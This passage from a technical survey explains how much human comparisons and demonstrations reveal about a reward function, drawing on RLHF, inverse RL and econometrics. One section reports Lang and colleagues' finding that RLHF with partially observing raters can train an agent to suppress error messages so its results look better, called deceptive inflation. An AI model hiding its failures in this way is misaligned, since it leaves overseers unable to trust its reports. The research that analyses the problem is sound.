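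Drago and colleagues also study raters who can call two options incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. In their rater model, unlimited answers identify the sum of the objectives but not each objective separately. With two objectives, the answers don't determine how strongly the objectives conflict or which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers even if the developer knows the scale of the conflict.

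### Comparisons without error

Now suppose raters always choose the response with the higher reward. A choice then shows the sign of a reward difference but not its size. If each response has its own score, even unlimited comparisons establish only a ranking. For three responses, scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as scores of 100, 2 and 1.9.

With the two-feature reward, each comparison rules out half of the plane of possible weights. Comparison 1 requires $w_1>0$, comparison 2 requires $w_2<2w_1$, and comparison 3 requires $w_2>w_1/2$. In the drawing below, each # marks a pair of weights that satisfies all three conditions. Each digit marks a pair that is ruled out and gives the number of the first comparison that rules it out.

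```
 w2
  6 |  1  1  1  2  2  2  #  #  #
  5 |  1  1  1  2  2  #  #  #  #
  4 |  1  1  1  2  2  #  #  #  #
  3 |  1  1  1  2  #  #  #  #  3
  2 |  1  1  1  2  #  #  3  3  3
  1 |  1  1  1  #  3  3  3  3  3
  0 |  1  1  1  3  3  3  3  3  3
 -1 |  1  1  1  3  3  3  3  3  3
    +----------------------------
      -2 -1  0  1  2  3  4  5  6   w1
```

The identified set is a wedge that extends up and to the right without bound. The developer knows that brevity matters between half as much and twice as much as accuracy. A response that gains 3 in accuracy and loses 1 in brevity must therefore win, but one that gains 1 in accuracy and loses 1 in brevity could win or lose.

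Repeating the same three comparisons a million times would not narrow the wedge, but adding a comparison with a new trade-off would. For example, asking whether a gain of 1 in accuracy is worth a loss of 1 in brevity would cut the wedge in half. Even comparisons at every possible trade-off would reveal only the ratio of the weights, because doubling both weights does not change any choice.

With more features, the identified set is an intersection of half-spaces, the higher-dimensional version of these half-planes. Linear programming can check whether any weights satisfy all the inequalities. Rawat describes a voting rule that uses this check to avoid rankings that no linear reward could produce.

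Perfect raters are less informative than raters who make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The same three comparisons gave exact weights when 27% of raters chose the loser, because mistakes become more common as the reward gap shrinks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a similar result for tasks with many steps. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

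### Comparisons of whole trajectories

In a task with several steps, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\dots$$

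For example, a robot starts next to a cup. It can leave the cup or pick it up. After picking it up, the robot can deliver or drop it. Leaving, delivering or dropping the cup ends the task. The table gives three possible rewards for these actions.

| Action | Original reward | With credit for picking up | Negative at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cup | 0 | 0 | −1.99 |
| Pick up the cup | 0 | 0.9 | −0.15 |
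| Deliver the cup | 2 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Drop the cup | −1 | −2 | −3.05 |

Let $\gamma=0.9$. Picking up and delivering the cup has a return of $0+0.9\times 2=1.8$ under the original reward and $0.9+0.9\times 1=1.8$ under the version with credit for picking up. The other two trajectories also have the same returns under both. The version that is negative at every step lowers all three returns by 1.99, so their differences stay the same. If raters compare only whole trajectories, they choose with the same probabilities under all three rewards.

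These rewards differ by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Potential shaping starts with any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state and is zero wherever the task ends. It then changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The version with credit for picking up sets $\Phi=1$ when the robot holds the cup and $\Phi=0$ otherwise. Over two steps, the new return is

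$$\big[R_1+\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[R_2+\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] = R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of the middle state cancels, and $\Phi(s_2)$ is zero because the task ends there. In longer trajectories, all the intermediate potentials cancel too. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every trajectory by the potential of its starting state.

Skalse and colleagues show that, with Bradley–Terry noise, rewards that fit the same feedback can differ only in this way on steps the agent can reach. In their setting, raters also compare trajectories with different starting states, so $\Phi$ must have the same value at every starting state.

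Raters of language models usually compare responses to the same prompt. If each word is a step, the prompt is the starting state, and the free constant $f(x)$ is minus the prompt's potential, which can differ from one prompt to the next. Comparisons of complete responses also leave open how a response's total score divides among its words, so a developer cannot learn from them which word in a wrong answer lost the rater's approval.

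Shorter clips can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose one clip shows the robot only picking up the cup and another shows it only leaving the cup. Half of raters would prefer the first clip under the original reward, compared with 71% under the version with credit for picking up. Skalse and colleagues find that unlimited comparisons of clips of every length identify the reward of every possible step exactly. This requires raters to judge a clip only by the rewards in it, not by the position it leaves the robot in.

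Researchers use "identifiable" in different ways. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies the term when unlimited comparisons reveal a reward that is behaviourally equivalent to the true one, even if the two differ. By that standard, potential shaping does not count as a failure of identification.

### Demonstrations

Instead of asking for comparisons, a developer can watch someone perform the task and infer the reward from their actions, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A common assumption is that the demonstrator usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones:

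$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V(S')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ is the long-run value of state $s$, and $S'$ is the next state, which may be random. Under the original reward, a demonstrator who controls the robot picks up the cup 86% of the time and, once holding it, delivers it 95% of the time.

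Potential shaping does not change these probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof. Replace $R$ by the shaped reward $R'$, and try the values $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ and $V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s)$. They satisfy the equation for long-run value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R+\gamma\Phi(S')-\Phi(s)+\gamma V(S')-\gamma\Phi(S')\big]=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The equation has only one solution, so these are the correct values for the shaped reward. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action available in state $s$. The factor $e^{-\Phi(s)}$ therefore appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the choice probability and cancels.

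The reverse also holds when the reward depends only on the state and the action. If two rewards produce the same choice probabilities, then $Q-V$ is the same for both, because it equals $\log\pi$. Setting $\Phi=V-V'$ and solving the equation for the rewards gives

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]-\Phi(s).$$

The identified set therefore contains every shaped version of the true reward and nothing else. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of each action's probability as a convenient representative of this set. These logarithms, shown in the last column of the cup table, reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, even though they give every action a negative reward.

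If the reward also depends on the next state, more rewards fit the same demonstrations. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A demonstrator who receives 4 for success and 0 for failure behaves the same way as one who receives 2 in either case, because only the expected reward affects the choice. Comparisons of trajectories can distinguish these rewards, since raters see whether each attempt succeeded.

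A demonstrator who never makes mistakes reveals even less. Skalse and colleagues consider one who takes every optimal action with positive probability and never takes a suboptimal one. The identified set then contains every reward with the same optimal actions. In the cup example, delivery could be worth 2 or 2,000. If the demonstrator could ignore some optimal actions, a reward of zero everywhere would fit too, because it would make every action optimal.

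### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Following Manski and Tamer, Skalse and colleagues describe the whole identified set for each kind of feedback. The first two rows of the table cover single responses, and the remaining rows list the main results from Skalse and colleagues. The table omits the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach, which most of these kinds of feedback do not constrain at all.

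| Feedback | What unlimited data determine | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of responses | Reward differences within each linked group | A constant for each group, and all rewards outside the support |
| Error-free comparisons of responses | The ranking within the support | Any change to the scores that keeps the ranking |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Every return | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start |
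| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Differences between returns | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments | The reward of every possible step | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | The ranking of returns | At least a positive scale factor and shaping with equal starting potentials |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The ranking of fragments | A positive scale factor and, in some environments, any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero |
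| Error-free choices between lotteries over trajectories | Returns up to a constant and a scale factor | A positive scale factor and shaping with equal starting potentials |
| Demonstrations with softmax noise | Differences in long-run value between actions | Any potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward divides among its outcomes |
| Perfect demonstrations | The optimal actions in the states visited | Any reward that keeps those actions optimal |

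Asking raters for exact returns narrows the set of possible rewards only slightly more than Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories do. Exact returns determine the additive constant that comparisons leave unknown, but they still don't determine how the return divides among the steps.

When raters make no mistakes, their choices between lotteries provide more information than a ranking alone. A rater who prefers a guaranteed medium outcome to an even chance of the best and the worst reveals that the medium outcome is worth more than the average of the other two. Enough choices of this kind recover the relative sizes of the differences between returns, but not the unit of reward.

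Combining two kinds of feedback leaves only the rewards that fit both, which helps when each kind rules out rewards that the other allows. For example, exact long-run values of actions rule out potential shaping, and exact returns rule out moving reward between an action's possible outcomes. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback fail to rule out similar rewards within a single environment. For a developer who already has unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories, softmax demonstrations in the same environment add no information about the rewards for steps that the agent can reach.

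### The earlier result in econometrics

Econometricians had found the problem with demonstrations before IRL existed as a field, and before Ng and Russell published their algorithms for it in 2000. The problem arises in dynamic discrete choice, where an economist observes a series of decisions, such as when to replace a bus engine, and infers the preferences behind them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the non-identification result to Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller in 1993, John Rust in 1994, Ng and colleagues in 1999, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

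The two fields explain imperfect choices differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the decision maker always takes the best action given shocks that the economist cannot see. In the most common form of IRL, the agent receives a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. Kang proves that the two models produce the same distribution of trajectories when the shocks follow a standard Gumbel distribution shifted to mean zero and the bonus has a matching weight. In that case, data on states and actions cannot show which explanation is correct.

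Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in these models. In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch gave the corresponding result in IRL terms. Skalse and colleagues then extended the analysis to rewards that depend on the next state and to comparisons of trajectories, which econometricians do not usually study.

Rawat and Rust explain the shortage of information by taking ratios of choice probabilities:

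$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

These ratios determine the differences in value between actions in the same state, but not the level of value in that state. The cup example has two states in which the robot chooses between two actions, so the observer needs four rewards but sees only two independent probabilities. The two missing numbers are the potentials at the start and when the robot holds the cup.

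This count assumes that the observer knows the discount factor and what outcomes the demonstrator expects from each action. Rawat and Rust treat both as unknown, which makes the identified set larger. Econometricians often assume that people's expectations match the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a demonstrator may leave the cup because they care little about delivering it or because they overestimate the risk of spilling it.

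## How the set grows when the rater model is in doubt

Mistaken expectations are only one reason people's choices can misrepresent what they want. If a developer assumes nothing about how people make choices, the identified set contains every reward.

### No assumptions about how values lead to choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this extreme case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their term "planner" means whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with someone's behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given that reward.

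Every reward is compatible with every behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always behaves in the observed way. By Manski's definition, the reward is then not even partially identified. Other compatible pairs of planner and reward are less trivial. Suppose a demonstrator always picks up the cup and delivers it.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the long-run return | 2 for delivering, −1 for dropping, 0 otherwise |
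| Minimises the long-run return | −2 for delivering, 1 for dropping, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for picking up or delivering, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for picking up or delivering, 0 otherwise |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything |

If an observer knows that a demonstrator acts optimally, watching them in more environments removes some of the ambiguity. Here it may not help, because the planner is also unknown. Hedging between the candidate rewards also has limited value. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall. For example, if each of two options is worth either −1 or 1, always choosing the same option could fall short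 by 2, and tossing a coin could still fall short by 1 on average.

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A short program can apply a planner to a reward to reproduce the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pairs in which the planner ignores the reward or considers only the immediate reward are close to this limit. Given a description of the behaviour, a programmer needs only a few extra lines to write "reward 1 for whatever the person does" and "take the action with the highest reward".

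Simplicity also does not distinguish a reward from its negative. Adding two minus signs turns the maximising pair into the minimising pair, so the two pairs are about equally simple.

These results depend on the programming language. The proofs assume a language that can express operations such as negation in short programs, but in a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the planner and reward that people would find reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a realistic planner must specify the strength of every bias, including how much more irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. The result about negative rewards does not depend on this conjecture and is more worrying for a developer.

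*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, points out that physicists can use either of two theories that make identical predictions. But a developer needs to know which of two rewards is right even if both imply identical behaviour by a person, because a policy trained on the wrong one could do the opposite of what that person wants.

People often agree when they judge each other's values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about rationality that they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Even a modest one can rule out many candidate rewards, as Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) show in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Their raters share one reward, but some are reliable, some answer at random and some systematically choose the worse option. Rater $k$ prefers the first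 option with probability $\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R)$, where $\Delta R$ is the reward difference and $\alpha_k$ is negative for raters who systematically choose the worse option. If the raters' comparisons overlap enough and the largest $|\alpha_k|$ is set to 1, unlimited data leave only the true reward and its negative, each up to an additive constant. Assuming that most raters are reliable then identifies the true one. In simulations where this assumption held, the method chose the correct sign about 99% of the time.

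### Differences that raters do not notice

Raters who want to choose the better response may still miss what makes it better. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* allows for this by changing the log-odds that a rater prefers response $i$ to response $j$ to

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j).$$

Here $R$ is the reward that the rater would assign after considering everything relevant. The attention $\beta_{ij}\ge 0$ measures how strongly the reward difference affects the choice. The default $\eta_{ij}$ covers influences such as the order of the responses or a familiar format. The Bradley–Terry model sets $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0$ for every pair.

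If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the log-odds are 1. Many explanations fit:

| Attention | Default | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 |

An even vote is just as ambiguous, because the two responses may be equally good or one may contain a serious error that raters overlooked. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even vote always implies equal rewards, so the model is least reliable for the errors that are hardest to spot.

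The paper proves that no amount of passive data, meaning choices without any measurement of how raters made them, can separate reward, attention and defaults. For any rewards and any attention levels, setting $\eta_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-\beta_{ij}(R_i-R_j)$ reproduces the votes exactly. If the developer assumes there are no defaults, a majority for A shows that A has the higher reward, but the size of the gap remains unknown because attention can differ from pair to pair. This removes the advantage that Bradley–Terry comparisons had over error-free ones. An even vote reveals nothing, since raters may have ignored the difference.

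Even the fitted ranking can be wrong. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. Raters easily notice why B is better than C, but A's advantages are subtle. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of votes on each pair gives scores of about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, which puts B first.

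Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that explains the reversal. When each response has its own score and the developer compares randomly drawn pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their Borda scores, which are their probabilities of beating a randomly drawn candidate. In this example, B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%.

A developer could detect the problem here, because the log-odds do not sum to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* looks for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds came from loops that no set of scores can represent, compared with the 2.5% that sampling error alone would produce on average. The excess is statistically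 significant but small. It does not show that attention was the cause, because pooling votes from different people and prompts might also produce it.

### Options that people never considered

Economists have a similar problem when they don't know which options a person considered. Someone who buys a laptop may prefer it to every other laptop or may not know about the others. Molinari describes Manski's 1977 general model of such choices. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that everyone considers every option.

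Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that each person considers at least a known number of options. With five options, a person who considers at least four must choose one of their best two, while a person who considers at least two might choose anything except their least favourite. If people may consider only one option, their choices reveal nothing about their preferences. The model therefore predicts a random set of choices, and Artstein's theorem gives the inequalities that define the sharp identified set.

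Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to car collision insurance, where households chose a deductible, the amount they must pay themselves after an accident. Earlier studies of risky choices had sometimes inferred an implausibly strong aversion to risk. Barseghyan and colleagues found that mild aversion can explain the households' choices if different households considered different sets of deductibles. In their model, more than three in four households must have considered only some of the available deductibles.

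When raters compare two responses, some may read only one and choose it. The developer can still learn something by putting an upper bound on the share who do this. Suppose that 60% of raters choose A and that at most 20% read only one response. Any of those 20% may have chosen the response they would have liked less, so the share who would prefer A after reading both lies between 40% and 80%. This interval is twice as wide as the one for a 20% skip rate, because the developer can see who skipped a comparison but not who read only one response.

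### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some differences are invisible however carefully raters look. An AI agent may run commands on a computer and show its user only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees an observation $o$ and forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about the sequence of events $s$ that produced it. The rater then compares the expected returns:

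$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\Big(\textstyle\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)-\sum_s B(s\mid o')\,G(s)\Big),$$

where $G(s)$ is the true return and the noise has the usual Bradley–Terry form.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit. The agent can also suppress error messages. If CUDA does not appear in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it and that the agent hid a failure. The table uses one setting from the paper.

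| What happened | True return | Return as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver installed, CUDA not attempted | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

If the installation succeeds half the time, trying it with errors shown has an average return of 3.5. Trying it with errors hidden has a true average return of 3 but an apparent average return of 4.5. Standard RLHF treats the apparent returns as true, so it trains the agent to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

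A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver. RLHF instead trains the agent to attempt the installation with errors shown, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than a silent log. Giving up true return to avoid looking worse than it is makes the agent guilty of overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and standard RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to the truly optimal ones, that policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

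A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can fit the returns to the formula above instead. The feedback then determines the expected return for each observation, up to a common constant. But the developer can't detect a change to the true returns if some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. Lang and colleagues call these changes the ambiguity.

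In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks the two cases are equally likely. Raising the return of success with errors suppressed from 11 to 31, and lowering the return of ordinary success from 11 to −9, leaves the average at 11, so the feedback does not change. But the best policy is now to suppress errors. Potential shaping is much less dangerous because it leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.

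The ambiguity sometimes disappears even when the rater can't tell two sequences apart. In another example from the paper, a silent log could mean that the agent either installed a package successfully or skipped it. Comparisons of other sequences determine the return from skipping, because those sequences contain some of the same steps. The developer can then work out the return from a silent success.

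Lang and colleagues tested the approach with simulated raters in four settings where standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy. Modelling the raters' beliefs produced the optimal policy in three of them. The ambiguity explains the failure. It was also present in one of the successes, which the researchers attribute to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

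If the developer doesn't know the rater's beliefs, even more returns fit the feedback. A rater would assign a silent log an apparent return of −2 if they thought a hidden failure had a probability of 50% and a return of −5. A rater who thought the probability was only 10% but the return was −29 would give the same feedback.

People are unlikely to form beliefs about every detail of a long sequence of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore model beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to hold the ball when it was only in front of it. A developer who knows what such a rater believed can attribute the approval to grasping.

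The ambiguity disappears if the feature combinations that the rater believes in, across all observations, span every combination that can occur. This resembles the condition for identifying a linear Bradley–Terry reward, but applies to what raters believe rather than what actually happened. The developer can use a broader belief model in place of the exact one if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the exact one allows, and if it satisfies the same spanning condition. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but have not tested this.

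### Raters who disagree

So far, we have assumed that all raters share a single reward. But people disagree about what makes a good response, and a vote share doesn't show why. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) derives the full set of explanations for a given share when raters are anonymous and must choose. If 70% of votes go to A, every rater may choose A 70% of the time, or 70% of raters may always choose A and the rest always B, or 40% may always choose A while the other 60% have no preference and pick at random.

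Suppose the developer wants to know whether A is better on average. Compared with B, 70% of raters gain 1 from A and 30% lose 10. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, A's win rate is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-10)\approx 0.512.$$

The fitted reward gap favours A by about 0.05, but the average gain is $0.7\times 1-0.3\times 10=-2.3$. If the minority lost 100 instead of 10, the average would fall to −29.3, but the win rate would barely change. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give a general version of this example in *The Sign Estimator*.

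*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) explains the general reason. Let $L$ be a rater's gain from A. Pooled votes reveal the average of $\sigma(L)$, but the developer wants the average of $L$. The logistic function $\sigma$ is steep near zero and nearly flat far from it, so a further loss barely changes the vote of someone who already strongly prefers B. If $\sigma$ were a straight line, the two averages would always favour the same response.

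Suppose the developer knows that no rater gains or loses more than 10. With a win rate of 0.512, the average gain could then be anything from about −3.1 to 3.4. It reaches the upper end if 46.9% of raters gain 10 and the rest lose 2.44. Without a limit on gains and losses, the vote does not restrict the average at all. Comparing more responses does not necessarily resolve the uncertainty. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs groups of raters whose pooled votes are even on every pair, although one response has the highest average reward. Any of the responses could be the one with the highest average, and the votes would not identify it.

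Aiyer and Shao show that asking each rater to repeat the same comparison can recover the ranking by average reward, but real datasets contain few votes per person. A Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. The method also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that the developer knows how consistent they are. Without this assumption, the developer cannot tell from repeated comparisons whether someone who almost never chooses A would lose a great deal from it, or would lose only a little and rarely makes mistakes.

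Aouad and colleagues show that if rewards are linear and the feature differences follow a normal distribution, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices, so the raters with the clearest preferences have the least influence. In a single comparison, this variance is about 0.20 for a rater with a reward gap of 1 and 0.00005 for a rater with a gap of 10.

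Their sign estimator avoids this bias if individual rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average, so that equal deviations above and below it are equally likely. If A and B are equally good on average, the deviations cancel and each wins half the votes. Raising A's average reward increases its win rate, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher average reward. Instead of minimising the logistic loss, the sign estimator picks the scores that match as many individual votes as possible. With unlimited data, this recovers the ranking by average reward. Under further conditions on the comparisons, it also recovers the direction of the average weights in a linear reward, though not their size.

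The estimator needs more data than a correctly specified Bradley–Terry model. Its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for Bradley–Terry. Nonparametric methods estimate the whole distribution of raters' weights, but they become very slow as the number of features grows. For unrestricted preferences, Aouad and colleagues note that the best methods known only limit the worst-case loss of average welfare, called distortion, to a constant factor.

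Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated people. A language model predicted each person's preferences between pairs of answers from a summary of a real person's survey responses. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63 degrees under standard reward learning to 41 degrees. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average fell from 12–13% to 8%. The simulated preferences violated the symmetry assumption, which suggests the method can tolerate some asymmetry. However, 41 degrees is still a large error, and the test used a language model's predictions instead of human votes.

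The symmetry assumption also excludes cases where a small group has a lot to lose. In the example with an average gain of −2.3, 70% of raters are 3.3 above the average and 30% are 7.7 below it. The sign estimator matches the majority preference and ranks A higher, as the Bradley–Terry fit does.

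## The case for adding assumptions until one reward remains

The standard training objective uses only one reward function, even when many fit the feedback. Some researchers therefore add assumptions until one reward remains. They can point out that nobody avoids assumptions. Even the bounds on the reward gap for skipped comparisons relied on the Bradley–Terry model, and without any assumption about how people choose, the identified set contains every reward. A developer who picks a reward without explanation has also made an assumption, but an unstated one. Stating it lets other people dispute it, and data can sometimes refute it.

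*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) gives another reason economists want a single answer. They need the exact reward to predict how people would respond to a change, such as a new coupon, whereas IRL researchers often accept any reward that reproduces the observed behaviour.

Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had changed so little that past data could not directly show the effect of lowering it. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and then simulated other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could benefit most Danes, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If they had kept every set of preferences that fitted past purchases, they might have got conflicting predictions.

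### Anchor actions

As in the cup example, a demonstrator's behaviour gives the observer one number too few in each state to determine the rewards. With $n$ states and $m$ actions in each, the observer has $n(m-1)$ independent numbers from which to infer $nm$ rewards.

An anchor action is one whose reward the observer claims to know in advance. One anchor in each state supplies the $n$ missing numbers. Hotz and Miller used this idea in 1993, and it became the standard solution in dynamic discrete choice.

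Equal numbers of equations and unknowns do not guarantee a unique solution, but Kang proves that there is one here. Write $a_s$ for the anchor in state $s$. The proof first finds the long-run value of each state from

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')\mid s,a_s]-\log\pi(a_s\mid s).$$

The observer knows everything in this equation except the values of the states. There is one equation for each state, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. The remaining rewards then follow from

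$$r(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')\mid s,a].$$

In the cup example, the demonstrator leaves the cup 13.66% of the time and, once holding it, drops it 4.74% of the time. Suppose the observer knows that leaving the cup has a reward of 0 and dropping it has a reward of −1. Dropping the cup ends the task, so the value of holding it is $-1-\log 0.0474\approx 2.05$. The reward for delivering it is then $2.05+\log 0.9526\approx 2$. In the same way, the value of the starting state is 1.99 and the reward for picking up the cup is 0, so the observer has recovered all four original rewards.

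The calculation covers only states that the demonstrator visits, and it again takes the discount factor and the likely results of each action as known. It also requires a believable anchor. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' study of readers of serialised fiction. Readers can always stop, and the researchers assumed that stopping has a reward of 0 and no further consequences. That assumption is easier to defend than a guess about how much someone enjoys a particular chapter.

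*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that the observer can identify the rewards by knowing the average reward that some reference policy would earn in each state, without knowing the reward of any single action. For example, a robot that chose at random would earn 0 on average in the starting state and 0.5 when holding the cup. Those two averages also identify all four rewards. An anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes the same action in a given state. The general version is useful because a developer may be able to run the reference policy and measure its rewards, which replaces an assumption with data.

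### Two thresholds for a mean and a spread

Anchors can also fix the unit of reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* describes each response by a mean reward $r$ and a spread $s$, which represents disagreement about the response's quality. Comparisons alone don't determine the common scale of $r$ and $s$.

The paper adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. If quality follows a normal distribution, the shares above the two thresholds are

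$$q_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_1}{s}\right),\qquad q_2=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_2}{s}\right).$$

These are two equations with two unknowns. Writing $z_1=\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2=\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$, the solution is

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

Let the thresholds be 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "excellent". If 84% of judgements call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean and spread are both about 2. If 98% call it acceptable and 50% still call it excellent, the mean is still about 2 but the spread is only about 1.

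The numbers 0 and 2 are conventions that set the zero and the unit of reward. The normal distribution and the claim that "acceptable" means the same thing for every prompt are real assumptions. The developer can partly test both, because the means and spreads estimated from the labels predict how often each response will win a comparison.

The method improved on existing reward models on four datasets in which raters disagreed, but the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The researchers scored each response and checked whether the score passed each threshold, so each response had one fixed pair of labels. The proof instead requires the share of judgements above each threshold. The experiments show that the extra labels help, but not that the estimated spread measures human disagreement.

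### Weaker assumptions about rater noise

A developer can also drop one doubtful assumption and still learn something useful from the others. The Bradley–Terry model specifies exactly how the chance of a mistake falls as the reward gap grows. In 1975, Manski proposed the maximum score estimator, which works without specifying this relationship. With two options, it is enough to assume that the one with the higher reward is chosen more than half the time.

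Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let $d_i$ be the winner's advantage in each feature in comparison $i$. The estimator chooses the weights that agree with as many individual choices as possible:

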